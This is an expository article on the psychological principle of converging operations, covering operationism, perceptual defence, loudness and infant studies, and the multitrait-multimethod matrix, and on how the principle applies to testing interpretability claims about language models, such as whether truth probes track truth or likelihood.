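# Converging operations: the principle from psychology and its use in testing claims about neural networks

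## Constructs, operational definitions and four ways of looking inside a network

Converging operations is a research principle that psychologists set out in the 1950s for testing claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as what a person perceives or how anxious they are. The principle is that such a claim becomes more credible when different procedures agree and together rule out the other explanations that each result leaves open. Researchers who study neural networks now make similar claims about what a network represents internally, and they also have several procedures for testing them.

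A single result can have two good explanations. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether such models represent the truth or falsehood of simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They ran true and false statements through models of the LLaMA-2 family, recorded some of the numbers the models computed, and trained a classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only those numbers. In the larger models, these probes generally worked on statements about other subjects too. One explanation is that the models represent truth. Another is that the probes learned to recognise likely text, which would also have sorted most of the statements correctly, because the model tended to assign higher probabilities to the true ones. Truth and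 the logarithm of that probability correlated at 0.85 for the statements about cities and at 0.95 for a second set, about the meanings of Spanish words, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Marks and Tegmark recognized this problem and built tests to guard against it, but the problem remains. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) paired honest answers with false ones that the same model gave while playing a character such as a flat-earther. The honest answer was more likely in 83.1% of pairs on average. They then built a test in which the false answer was always more likely. Some published probes still separated true from false almost perfectly, while others did little better than guessing.

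A construct is a property or process that researchers infer from measurements rather than observe. Anxiety, hunger and intelligence are constructs, and so is truth as something that a model represents. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave psychologists their standard treatment of how to show that a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. This is difficult because rival explanations can account for a result without involving the construct. Likelihood is one rival to truth. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe earlier work in which the output of truthfulness probes also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, list coherence and likelihood among the things that their own truth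 probes may track instead of belief.

### Operational definitions

A researcher who wants to study anger cannot measure it directly, so they measure loudness of voice or blood pressure instead. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes the usual textbook account, in which these indirect measures become the operational definitions of anger. An operation here is a concrete procedure for producing or measuring something, including its materials, the response it records and the analysis that follows. For blood pressure, the operation includes the insult that provokes the subject, the cuff, the timing of the readings and the way the researcher averages them.

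The idea came from physics. Percy Williams Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ways of measuring pressure. Einstein's special relativity had also unsettled him. Einstein recognised that judging whether two events happen at the same time takes a different procedure when they are far apart than when they are in the same place. Bridgman concluded that physicists had been talking about distant simultaneity without settling what they meant by it. In *The logic of modern physics*, Bridgman (1927) generalised this into the thesis that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

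His main example was length. People measure a table by laying a ruler along it, and the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. Neither procedure is possible for a distant star, so astronomers rely on a longer chain of inference. Bridgman held that these procedures define different concepts and that, strictly, each should have its own name. He did allow scientists to keep one word where two procedures overlap and give the same numbers within experimental error. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, he regarded that agreement only as a practical reason for keeping the word. Scientists still had to demonstrate that both procedures measure the same feature of the world.

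Bridgman wrote mainly about physics, but his thesis had its greatest effect in psychology, where behaviourists wanted to get rid of introspection, the practice of treating people's reports on their own experience as data. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* describes an early case from 1930, when the psychologist H. M. Johnson examined Fechner's law. The law is usually written γ = k log(β/b), where β is the size of a stimulus, b is the threshold value and k is a constant. Psychologists commonly read γ as the intensity of the sensation the stimulus causes. Johnson objected that γ means no more than the operations that produce it. He argued that anyone who equates γ with felt intensity must first specify a separate operation for measuring that intensity, and then see whether the two results match.

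Stanley Smith Stevens turned this kind of criticism into a programme. He was a young Harvard psychologist who had written his dissertation on how people perceive tones, and in two papers of 1935 he asked psychologists to define all their concepts by public and repeatable operations. Experience itself, for scientific purposes, came down to discriminating reactions, because other people can observe and record a reaction. The programme spread fast. Verhaegh quotes the psychologist Sigmund Koch, who remembered that within a few years virtually everyone in the field was an operationist of some kind, and most textbooks still teach that definitions ought to be operational. (Bridgman was less pleased. He disagreed with Stevens about what the idea was for, and he later conceded that his sentence about synonymy went too far when people took it out of context.)

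Read literally, the thesis makes it impossible to check a measurement. If each operation defines its own concept, then loudness of voice measures voice-anger and blood pressure measures pressure-anger. The two sets of numbers may rise and fall together, but they cannot confirm or contradict each other about anger, because they don't measure the same thing. If instead a single operation is enough, and anger simply is a rise in blood pressure under certain conditions, then a subject whose pressure is up because he has just run up the stairs is angry by definition, and no observation could show that the procedure had picked up exertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and asking whether it measures the right thing makes no sense.

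The truth probe has the same problem. If "the model represents truth" means only that the probe gives true statements high scores, the claim is correct whenever the probe works, even if the probe is tracking likelihood. Anyone who objects that it may be tracking likelihood already means more by "truth" than a score on one probe. Psychologists in the 1950s accepted that a construct is more than a single measurement. They still required explicit procedures, but they treated each operational definition as a provisional and partial measure of a construct that other procedures could also measure. This approach acquired the name "converging operations" in 1956. The term refers to a set of operations whose results together eliminate rival explanations that each result alone would leave open.

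### Activations and directions

Applying the principle to a neural network requires knowing which operations are available. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. The model then uses the final lists to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A network's activations are the numbers it computes at internal points while processing an input. Researchers with access to the model can record any of these activations. They can also overwrite them during a calculation, which no psychologist can do with a human subject.

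A list of d numbers marks a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is typically in the thousands. A direction is a vector in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, and the activations for favourable film reviews clustered in the upper right and those for unfavourable reviews in the lower left. An arrow from the middle of the unfavourable cluster to the middle of the favourable one would be a candidate for the sentiment direction. Marks and Tegmark found one of their truth directions this way, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

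The practice rests on an assumption that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the linear representation hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The first part of the hypothesis is that an activation's distance along the direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, which justifies reading the concept from the direction. The second part is that moving the activation along the direction changes the model's behaviour to match, which justifies writing to the direction. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that no single direction describes well. Even where it holds, the direction need not line up with any one of the numbers in the list, so a researcher usually has to search for it.

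### Four methods applied to a film review

A short film review reads, "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and I would gladly see it again." A researcher gives it to a language model, followed by the words "Overall, this film is", and records an output score, which is the probability of "good" as the next word minus the probability of "bad". The construct is the sentiment of the review as the model represents it. Suppose the score is 0.6. This number and those that follow are invented.

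A probe is a classifier, usually a simple one, that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. For sentiment, they would collect several thousand reviews that people have labelled favourable or unfavourable, run each through the model, and save the activation at one fixed place, such as the last token in a middle layer. They would then train the classifier to predict the label from the activation. Given the activation for the review about the thin plot, the trained probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, say 0.93, which is the estimated probability that the review is favourable. The probe's accuracy is the share of reviews outside the training set that it labels correctly. Probing does not change how the model runs.

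Ablation alters a model's activations while it processes a review. The researcher chooses part of the activations, perhaps the output of one layer, and sets it to zero or replaces it with something uninformative, such as its average over many reviews. The rest of the calculation then continues from the altered values. The method takes a review and a choice of what to remove, and gives the change in the output score. If the score drops from 0.6 to 0.1, the ablation had an effect of −0.5, and the original score depended in some way on the altered part.

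Activation patching, a close relative of ablation, replaces an activation with the one the network computes on a different input. The second input might be the same review with "dreadful" in place of "superb". The researcher saves an activation from the run on the altered review, inserts it at the same place in the run on the original, and measures how far the output score moves towards the altered review's score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) illustrates the method with two prompts about the capitals of Italy and France. Inserting activations from the first prompt into the second shows which of them matter for answering "Rome" or "Paris". It does not show how the model comes to answer with a city, because both prompts require one.

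Attribution scores each part of the input, or each component inside the network, by how much it contributes to an output. Many attribution methods rely on the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if one of the numbers feeding into it changed very slightly. Here, attribution takes the review and the output score and gives each word a number, perhaps 0.4 for "superb", −0.2 for "thin" and almost nothing for "the". Researchers can score layers or directions the same way. Sharkey and colleagues note that testing every component of a large model by intervention typically takes a separate run for each, and that a gradient-based approximation is much faster.

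Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. The researcher gives the network a review, adds a vector such as the sentiment direction, scaled to set the strength of the change, and records the new output score. For example, adding the sentiment direction might raise the score of an unfavourable review from −0.5 to 0.3. If the model writes freely instead of just completing a sentence, the researcher can count how many of its texts are favourable with and without the vector.

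A probe returns a probability, ablation and steering return a change in the output, and attribution returns a list of contributions. A ruler and a light beam agree when they give the same length, but a probe score of 0.93 and an ablation effect of −0.5 cannot match in that way. They agree only in the sense that the same construct would explain both. Each result could also have a different explanation. The probe may be detecting genre, if the favourable reviews in its training set were mostly about dramas and the unfavourable ones mostly about horror films. The ablation may have damaged the model's ability to finish the sentence at all. When two of these methods agree, we therefore need to ask which rival explanations their agreement rules out.

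## How converging operations rule out rival explanations

The American psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen named the principle in their 1956 paper *Operationism and the Concept of Perception*. They were objecting to the kind of operationism that Stevens had made popular, which reduced experience to discriminating reactions. On that view, perceiving something is just responding to it, and psychologists don't need a separate concept of perception. Garner, Hake and Eriksen thought experimenters need to distinguish perceiving from responding. They treated perception as a process between the stimulus and the response, which researchers have to infer from the relation between the two.

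A single response can't identify a process such as perception, because the response also depends on how people answer. Someone who fails to name a word after a brief flash may not have seen it, or may have seen it and kept quiet. We can write the response as r = g(p(s)), where s is the stimulus, p is the process of perceiving, and g is whatever turns the perception into an answer. The experimenter only chooses s and records r, so if r changes, the cause could be in p or g, and collecting more answers of the same kind won't show which.

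Garner, Hake and Eriksen's remedy was to use more than one procedure. They defined converging operations as any set of two or more experimental operations that allow "the selection or elimination of alternative hypotheses or concepts" that could explain a result. They added that the operations must not be perfectly correlated. If two procedures would give matching results whichever explanation was true, the researcher learns no more from running both than from running one.

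### A loudness judgment that followed the choices on offer

Garner had published a clear example two years earlier. Psychologists were building scales of loudness by asking people to judge when one tone was half as loud as another. These scales are valid only if the judgments reflect how loud the tones sound. But a listener who isn't sure what "half as loud" means might choose a tone near the middle of whatever range the experimenter plays.

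In *Context Effects and the Validity of Loudness Scales* (1954), Garner played listeners a standard tone of 90 decibels and then a quieter one, and they said whether the quieter tone was more or less than half as loud. One group heard comparison tones between 55 and 65 decibels, another between 65 and 75, and a third between 75 and 85. If listeners judge loudness, and half-loudness lies at, say, 72 decibels, then the group with the quietest tones should call nearly all of them less than half as loud, and the group with the loudest tones should call nearly all of them more than half as loud. If listeners rely instead on the range of tones they hear, each group should place half-loudness near the middle of its own range.

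Each group placed the half-loudness point near the middle of its range, at roughly 60, 70 and 80 decibels. The highest of these has a hundred times the sound power of the lowest. Garner's result ruled out the explanation psychologists had wanted to be true, that the procedure measured how loud the tones sounded, but people may still be able to hear how loud a tone is. An experimenter who had tested only one range would have found a stable half-loudness point and could have confirmed it repeatedly.

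### Eliminating explanations one at a time

Research on perceptual defence had more explanations to separate than the loudness study, which had only two. Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, defines perceptual defence as a relative failure of perception itself, caused by the emotional character of a stimulus. The best-known early evidence came from Elliott McGinnies, who in 1949 flashed neutral and taboo words on a screen and lengthened the exposure until people could name each word. People needed longer exposures for the taboo words, which McGinnies took as a sign that they have trouble seeing words that disturb them.

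Davis Howes and Richard Solomon replied in 1950 with two other explanations. A student who glimpses an indecent word may want to be certain before saying it aloud to a professor. The taboo words were also less common in print, and people recognise familiar words more easily from a glimpse. So McGinnies's result has at least three possible explanations, which we can call seeing, reluctance and familiarity.

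An experimenter could separate them as follows:

1. Start with the original result. Seeing, reluctance and familiarity all predict that people will need longer exposures for taboo words, so the result eliminates none of them.
2. Choose an operation for which reluctance predicts something different. For example, teach people to answer with a certain neutral word whenever they see a certain taboo word, and the other way round. If reluctance is the cause, people should now be slow to respond to the neutral words, because these are the ones that require an indecent answer.
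3. Choose an operation for which familiarity predicts something different. For example, use neutral words that are as rare in print as the taboo ones. If familiarity is the cause, the difference should disappear.

The predictions look like this:

| Operation | If taboo words are harder to see | If people are reluctant to say them | If they are less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say each word they recognise | Longer exposures for taboo words | Longer exposures for taboo words | Longer exposures for taboo words |
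| People give swapped answers | Longer exposures for taboo words | Longer exposures for neutral words | Longer exposures for taboo words |
| Neutral words are equally rare | Longer exposures for taboo words | Longer exposures for taboo words | No difference |

If people need longer exposures for taboo words in all three experiments, only the first column of predictions matches every result. We can write the same reasoning with sets. Let E₁ be the set of explanations that fit the original result, E₂ the set of those that fit the result with swapped answers, and E₃ the set of those that fit the result with equally rare words. Then E₁ = {seeing, reluctance, familiarity}, E₂ = {seeing, familiarity} and E₃ = {seeing, reluctance}. Only explanations in all three sets fit every result, and E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ E₃ = {seeing}.

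The experimenter first lists the possible explanations, then looks for a procedure for which two of them predict different results. Platt (1964) urged scientists in every field to work this way, and complained that researchers had become "method-oriented" when they should be asking each day which hypothesis their next experiment could exclude. The truth-probe test by von Klinski and colleagues follows this pattern. The false answer was always the more likely one, so a probe that tracks likelihood should fail the test and a probe that tracks truth should pass.

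### Why repetition does not help

Suppose the experimenter repeats the original taboo-word study with five hundred people. This helps rule out chance as an explanation for the first result, but not reluctance or familiarity, since both predict the same result in the larger study. Apart from chance, the set of surviving explanations is still E₁.

Changing the procedure may not rule out these explanations either. The experimenter could move to another university, print the words in a different colour, or replace the screen with cards. None of these changes makes people less embarrassed or the taboo words more common, so reluctance and familiarity still predict the same result. Asking for written answers would rule out the unlikely explanation that taboo words are physically hard to pronounce, but someone who is reluctant to say a word to a professor may be just as reluctant to write it down.

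*Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication* discusses an experiment by Jack Brehm on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. People rated several objects, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. Their rating of the chosen object tended to rise and their rating of the rejected one to fall, as if they were persuading themselves that they had chosen well. Researchers reproduced this well-known effect in different laboratories, across decades and with different kinds of subjects, but every repetition had the same design flaw.

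The flaw is that ratings are imprecise. Two people may both give a toaster and a lamp six out of ten, although one slightly prefers the toaster and the other the lamp. Each will tend to choose the object they already preferred, and when they rate the objects again, their ratings will tend to move towards that preference. The gap between the objects' ratings can therefore grow without anyone changing their mind. Repeating the experiment would only measure this gap more precisely. A converging operation would collect both sets of ratings before people choose. The gap should still appear if imprecise ratings cause it, but not if making the choice changes people's attitudes, because nobody has chosen anything yet.

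Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of variation conceptual replication. The name can mislead, since a study that changes many things at once may still fail to rule out the important rival explanation. A new procedure can rule out the rival only if the rival and the proposed explanation predict different results for it.

### What the experiments on perceptual defence left open

By the mid-1960s researchers had tried several ways to deal with reluctance, which Natsoulas treats as a form of response bias. Response bias is any tendency to prefer some answers to others, whether from embarrassment or because common words come to mind more easily. Bootzin and Natsoulas (1965), in *Evidence for Perceptual Defense Uncontaminated by Response Bias*, flashed a word and then had people choose between two alternatives, which were both anxiety-arousing or both neutral to match the flashed word.

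In this design, both choices after an upsetting word are upsetting, so a general reluctance to choose upsetting words cannot push people away from the correct one. With exposures of 0.03 seconds, people were still less accurate on the anxiety-arousing words, even though their response bias did not differ between the two classes. The difference in accuracy shrank as people saw the words repeatedly, until it was no longer statistically significant.

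The experiment is good evidence against reluctance but weaker evidence for perceptual defence. Natsoulas describes another rival, which he calls the stimulus-effect hypothesis and credits to the psychologist Blum, and concludes that all the experiments in his review still needed operations to eliminate it. For example, people might see the upsetting word clearly for an instant but be rattled enough by it to choose badly. Giving them two upsetting alternatives does not rule this out, because the word on the screen is what rattles them. The decline over repeated exposures does not rule it out either, since both perceptual defence and being rattled could wear off as people get used to the words.

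The pairs may also differ in simpler ways. Two anxiety-arousing words might happen to look more alike than two neutral ones, which would make the choice between them harder. An experimenter could check this by having other people tell the words apart under conditions where emotion plays no part, though it isn't obvious how to arrange those conditions.

Researchers later hoped that signal detection theory would provide a general statistical solution. It separates how well people can tell two stimuli apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Suppose people see short and long lines and call each one "short" or "long". Let H be the proportion of long lines they call long, F the proportion of short lines they call long, and z the function that converts a proportion to a z-score. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures discrimination, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures bias. On a common interpretation,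 real changes in perception alter d′, while changes in c alone reflect how people choose to answer.

Witt, Taylor and colleagues reject this interpretation in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. An invented example shows why. At first, people call 69% of the long lines and 31% of the short lines "long", which gives d′ = 1 and c = 0. Then an illusion makes every line look longer by the same amount, and the percentages rise to 84% and 50%. Because both kinds of line have shifted equally, d′ is still 1, but c has moved to −0.5. The percentages could be exactly the same if the lines looked as they did before and people had only become more willing to say "long".

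The illusion and the new willingness to say "long" predict the same values of d′ and c, so we can't tell from a shift in c without any change in d′ whether perception or answering has changed. The two measures therefore aren't independent evidence on this question, even though d′ concerns discrimination and c concerns bias.

### Independence depends on the rival

Textbooks often give a looser version of the principle. A psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong applies the term to any use of several operational definitions of the same construct. Its example is stress. One questionnaire adds up points for recent events, so a man who has divorced (73 points), changed jobs (36) and changed his sleeping habits (16) scores 125. Other questionnaires ask about daily irritations or nervous feelings, and some researchers measure blood pressure or the hormone cortisol.

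The usefulness of agreement between these measures depends on what else might explain it. Gloomy people may remember more bad events, irritations and nervous moments. The three questionnaires would then agree even if gloomy people were under no more stress than anyone else. A cortisol reading does not rely on memory, so it can help separate stress from gloomy recall. It is much less useful for separating stress from physical illness, which can raise cortisol, disturb sleep and make people feel awful.

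Agreement between two measures does little by itself to show that they measure the same thing. Green, in *Operationism again*, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37. He was replying to R. C. Grace, who had argued that using several operations rescues operationism. Green answers that, on a literal reading of Bridgman, the operations have nothing to converge on except each other. He has no objection to taking several measures, but thinks that experimenters who do so already assume a construct that exists apart from the measurements.

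That seems right, but it hardly undermines how psychologists have used operational definitions in practice. Feest (2025), in *Operationism in Psychology*, argues that the psychologists' debate was closely tied to how they ran their experiments and was never about philosophical theories of meaning. In the taboo-word experiments, researchers had a reason to expect the results to agree if emotion impairs seeing and to disagree if people were merely embarrassed. They would have no such reason to expect a person's temperature in degrees to match their waist in inches.

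A stricter form of the textbook version requires that the operations share no confounds, where a shared confound is a single factor other than the construct that could produce the positive result of two or more of them. Garner, Hake and Eriksen's definition requires only that the operations be imperfectly correlated and help to decide between the explanations under consideration. The operations can still have something in common, as any two experiments must. Any two experiments on perception, for example, use subjects who know that somebody is testing them.

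The stricter rule also excludes useful sets of experiments. Suppose the taboo words in the original study were harder to read because of their letters, so that legibility is a third rival explanation, along with reluctance and familiarity. One experiment swaps the answers, a second matches the words for familiarity, and a third matches them for legibility. Any two of these experiments share a confound. For instance, legibility could explain the results of the first two, and reluctance could explain the results of the last two. But no single rival could explain all three results, so the experiments converge even though every pair breaks the rule.

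Following the rule doesn't guarantee success either, because several rivals can be true at once. The experiment with swapped answers rules out reluctance as the only cause, and the one with equally rare words rules out familiarity as the only cause, so the two experiments share neither confound. But people might be both embarrassed by taboo words and less familiar with them. With swapped answers, the effect of familiarity could outweigh the effect of reluctance, and taboo words would still need longer exposures. With equally rare words, reluctance alone could produce the difference. Together, reluctance and familiarity could explain both results even if taboo words are no harder to see.

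To exclude this combination, the experimenter has to swap the answers and match the words for familiarity in the same experiment. Familiarity then has no effect, and reluctance would make people need longer exposures for the neutral words. If people still need longer exposures for the taboo words, the two rival explanations can't account for the result, either separately or together. Where such an experiment is impractical, researchers have to judge the probability that different confounds happened to produce matching results.

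Two operations are therefore independent only with respect to a particular rival explanation. They are independent if that rival could produce the positive result of one without also producing the positive result of the other. Spoken and written answers are independent if the rival is difficulty in pronouncing a word, but probably not if it is embarrassment. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's 1959 matrix test deals with one important case, in which the rival is the measuring method itself.

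### Infants, who cannot say what they see

Unlike adults, infants in a perception experiment can't describe what they saw, even unreliably. Researchers often show an infant the same display repeatedly until the infant loses interest, and then show a different one. If the infant looks longer at the new display, the researchers conclude that the infant has noticed a difference. Bertenthal and Longo (2002) point out that this result shows only that the infant can tell the two displays apart, and that an indeterminate number of factors could explain how.

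Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, apply the 1956 principle to this problem. Their strategy is to test competing interpretations in one experiment after another until only one plausible account remains. Knowing how an ability works in adults and how it develops narrows the interpretations worth testing, but is not enough to identify the correct one. They illustrate the strategy with research on biomechanical motion, the way living bodies move. Researchers commonly study this with films that show only a few points of light on a walker's joints. Adults who watch these films immediately see a person walking.

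Suppose infants can tell such a film from one in which the same lights move in scrambled positions. They might see a person, or they might have noticed only that certain lights, such as those on the knee and the ankle, stay the same distance apart. Turning the film upside down preserves these distances, so infants who rely on them alone should not be able to tell the upright and inverted films apart. If they can, the next experiment has to address a new rival explanation, which is that they noticed the fastest lights are at the bottom of one film and at the top of the other.

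Researchers stop testing rival explanations when they run out of plausible ones, which may only mean that they haven't thought of the right one. Research on whether infants can count is an example. Prentice Starkey and Robert Cooper showed infants two dots over and over, and the infants then looked longer at three dots. The infants seemed to be responding to number, but every dot was the same size, as Feigenson (2002) notes, so three dots also had one and a half times as much total area and outline length as two.

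Clearfield and Mix (1999), in *Number Versus Contour Length in Infants' Discrimination of Small Visual Sets*, separated the effects of number and total outline length. They showed sixteen infants, aged six to eight months, either two or three black squares until the infants lost interest. They then alternated between displays with the same number of squares but a new total outline length, and displays with a new number of squares but the same total outline length. The infants regained interest when the outline length changed but not when the number changed.

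The experiment separates number from outline but not outline from area, so the infants may have been responding to area. Suppose, using invented sizes, that they first saw two squares with sides of 2 centimetres, which have a total outline of 16 centimetres and a total area of 8 square centimetres. Three squares with the same total outline have an area of about 5.3 square centimetres, while two squares with a total outline of 24 centimetres have an area of 18. The display with the new outline would then also have the larger change in area. The absence of a response to number is also less conclusive than a response would have been, because a weak effect could easily go unnoticed in only sixteen infants. Researchers still disagree about whether infants generally notice quantities such as outline and area more easily than number.

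All these experiments also rely on how long infants look, so changing the dots, squares or lights cannot rule out rival explanations that concern looking itself. An infant may notice a change but not find it interesting enough to look at for longer. LoBue (2020) describes how her team nearly missed a more complicated pattern in infants' attention to threats because their early studies used a single outcome measure. Further measures revealed the pattern.

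## Separating the trait from the method: the multitrait-multimethod matrix

When every result in a study depends on how long infants look, the measuring method could explain the results. Psychologists who study personality have the same problem with questionnaires and ratings. In 1920 Edward Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at .63. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two sets of scores don't tend to rise and fall together, so .63 is high for two qualities that have little to do with each other. Thorndike concluded that raters let their general impression of a teacher influence every judgment, which psychologists call a halo effect. But he had only common sense to go on in judging how strongly intelligence and voice ought to correlate.

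Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described every test as a trait-method unit and used comparison rather than common sense to separate the two parts. The trait is the characteristic that researchers want to measure, such as anxiety. The method is everything about the procedure that they could also use to measure something else, such as the questionnaire format or the rater. Both affect the scores. For example, two equally anxious people may score differently on an anxiety questionnaire because one of them tends to agree with any statement on a form. Variation in scores that comes from the procedure is called method variance.

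Suppose an anxiety questionnaire and a hostility questionnaire correlate at .6. Anxious people may be more hostile, or some people may tend to agree with statements on any questionnaire, whatever the statements say. A correlation of .3 between the anxiety questionnaire and an observer's ratings of anxiety would be some evidence that the questionnaire measures anxiety, but much weaker evidence if the questionnaire also correlated at .4 with the observer's ratings of hostility. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

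The design provides two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not also track traits it should be distinct from. Garner, Hake and Eriksen had asked for operations that eliminate rival explanations, and discriminant validity eliminates an important group of them, those in which the test measures some other trait. A truth probe needs the same kind of evidence to show that it is not just tracking likelihood. So does the claim that part of a network serves one particular task, which researchers can test by removing that part and checking whether performance on other tasks gets worse.

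### Reading a small matrix

Campbell and Fiske explained their test with invented correlations for three traits and three methods, which they labelled only with letters and numbers. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, makes the example easier to follow by imagining a study of schoolchildren. Two of the traits are self-esteem and self-disclosure, which is how readily a child tells others about themselves. Two of the methods are a questionnaire and a teacher's rating. This part of the matrix looks like this:

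| | Self-esteem, questionnaire | Self-disclosure, questionnaire | Self-esteem, teacher | Self-disclosure, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem, questionnaire | (.89) | | | |
| Self-disclosure, questionnaire | .51 | (.89) | | |
| Self-esteem, teacher | .57 | .22 | (.93) | |
| Self-disclosure, teacher | .22 | .57 | .68 | (.94) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is, for example when the same children answer the questionnaire twice. The two values of .57 are correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods. The .51 and the .68 are correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The two values of .22 are correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.

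Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for judging such a matrix:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. Here both correlations are .57. This is the evidence for convergent validity, and the remaining criteria concern discriminant validity.
2. Each of these same-trait correlations should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Here .57 is well above .22.
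3. Each same-trait correlation should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The questionnaire just meets this criterion, because .57 is higher than .51. The teachers' ratings do not, because .57 is lower than .68.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Checking this takes a third trait. Trochim's is locus of control, which is how far children believe that they control what happens to them. In the full matrix, self-esteem and self-disclosure are always more closely related to each other than either is to locus of control, although the general level of the correlations varies a lot.

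The second criterion may seem too obvious to need stating, as Campbell and Fiske admitted, but they found that published measures often failed it.

The matrix also shows method variance. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate at .51 when both scores come from the questionnaire, but at only .22 when one comes from the teacher instead. A real connection between the traits should raise both correlations, so if the measures are about equally reliable, the extra .29 comes from the questionnaire. For the teachers' ratings, the gap is .46. A researcher with only the questionnaire might have reported that children with high self-esteem are much more open about themselves, when more than half of the correlation came from how they answer questionnaires.

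### What published studies looked like

Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the data of earlier studies into matrices of this kind. One study, by E. E. Anderson in 1937, measured drives in rats with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at .87, about as high as the reliabilities of the two measures, which were .83 and .92. Rats that ran a lot when hungry also ran a lot when thirsty, perhaps because some rats run more than others. The two measures of hunger, one from each apparatus, correlated at .48. The two measures of thirst correlated at only .33, lower than one of the correlations between hunger on one apparatus and thirst on the other.

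Ratings of people did no better. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but the honesty ratings correlated at .12 with a word-association test of honesty.

The best-known failure is a test of social intelligence, the supposed ability to understand and deal with other people. It included subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising other people's mental states. In 1936 Robert Thorndike compared it with a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske treated the three social subtests as three methods of measuring social intelligence, and these correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Each correlated at least as strongly with the alertness subtest that used a similar task. Sense of humour, for instance, correlated at .48 with comprehension of prose. The results were therefore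 no good evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Some of the matrices show that a single correlation can mislead. Campbell had worked on a study of whether people have a general attitude to authority that covers both their father and their boss. In interviews, attitudes to the two correlated at .64, which on its own would suggest that they do. But when one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only .19 and .08. Even for attitude to the boss alone, the interview and checklist measures correlated at −.10.

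In another study, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated at .46 with an objective measure of intelligence, and their ratings of effort correlated at .40 with an objective measure of effort. But the ratings of intelligence also correlated at .46 with the objective measure of effort, so they did not distinguish a clever person from a hard-working one. A researcher who reported only the first two correlations could have presented them as evidence that peers judge both traits fairly well.

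Campbell and Fiske said they had not gone looking for bad examples, but they did look for a better one and chose an assessment of 124 first-year clinical psychology students. Each student gave self-ratings on 22 traits, such as assertive, cheerful and talkative. Three teammates who had lived with the student for six days also rated them, as did three staff members. This gives three comparisons between methods: staff with teammates, staff with self, and teammates with self.

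For each trait and each comparison, Campbell and Fiske counted how many of 42 correlations with other traits were higher than the same-trait correlation. For thirteen of the 22 traits, no more than ten of the 42 were higher in any of the three comparisons. This is good evidence that the ratings contained some information about those traits, but the standard is much looser than the second criterion, which allows no exceptions and which no trait fully met. For example, students' own ratings of assertiveness correlated .46 with their teammates' ratings of assertiveness and .48 with their teammates' ratings of talkativeness. When all 22 traits were considered, none consistently met the third criterion either.

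Fiske (1997), in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, describes the matrix as part of psychologists' common methodology but questions whether published matrices were any better than those of 1959.

### Independence comes in degrees

The staff had seen the other two sets of ratings before they made their own. Campbell and Fiske thought this had little influence because the staff had much other evidence, but Campbell and Fiske still put most weight on the comparison between teammate ratings and self-ratings. Staff and teammate ratings agreed best, which may be partly because the staff had seen the teammates' ratings. Both groups were also rating other people rather than themselves, and each set of ratings combined the views of three people, which reduces individual bias.

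Examples like this led Campbell and Fiske to treat independence as a matter of degree. Comparisons range from giving the same test twice, where agreement is called reliability, to using two methods that are as different as possible, where agreement is called validity. Many comparisons fall in between. Correlating the two halves of a test is slightly closer to validity than repeating the whole test, because the halves contain different questions.

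A study of small groups by Edgar Borgatta includes several of these degrees. Observers rated each person's popularity and expansiveness (a reputation for liking many others) in the same task, and the two ratings correlated at .84. When the group members themselves supplied the data, popularity came from the choices each person made and expansiveness from guesses about other people's choices. The same people did both tasks, but the tasks were different, and the correlation was only .47.

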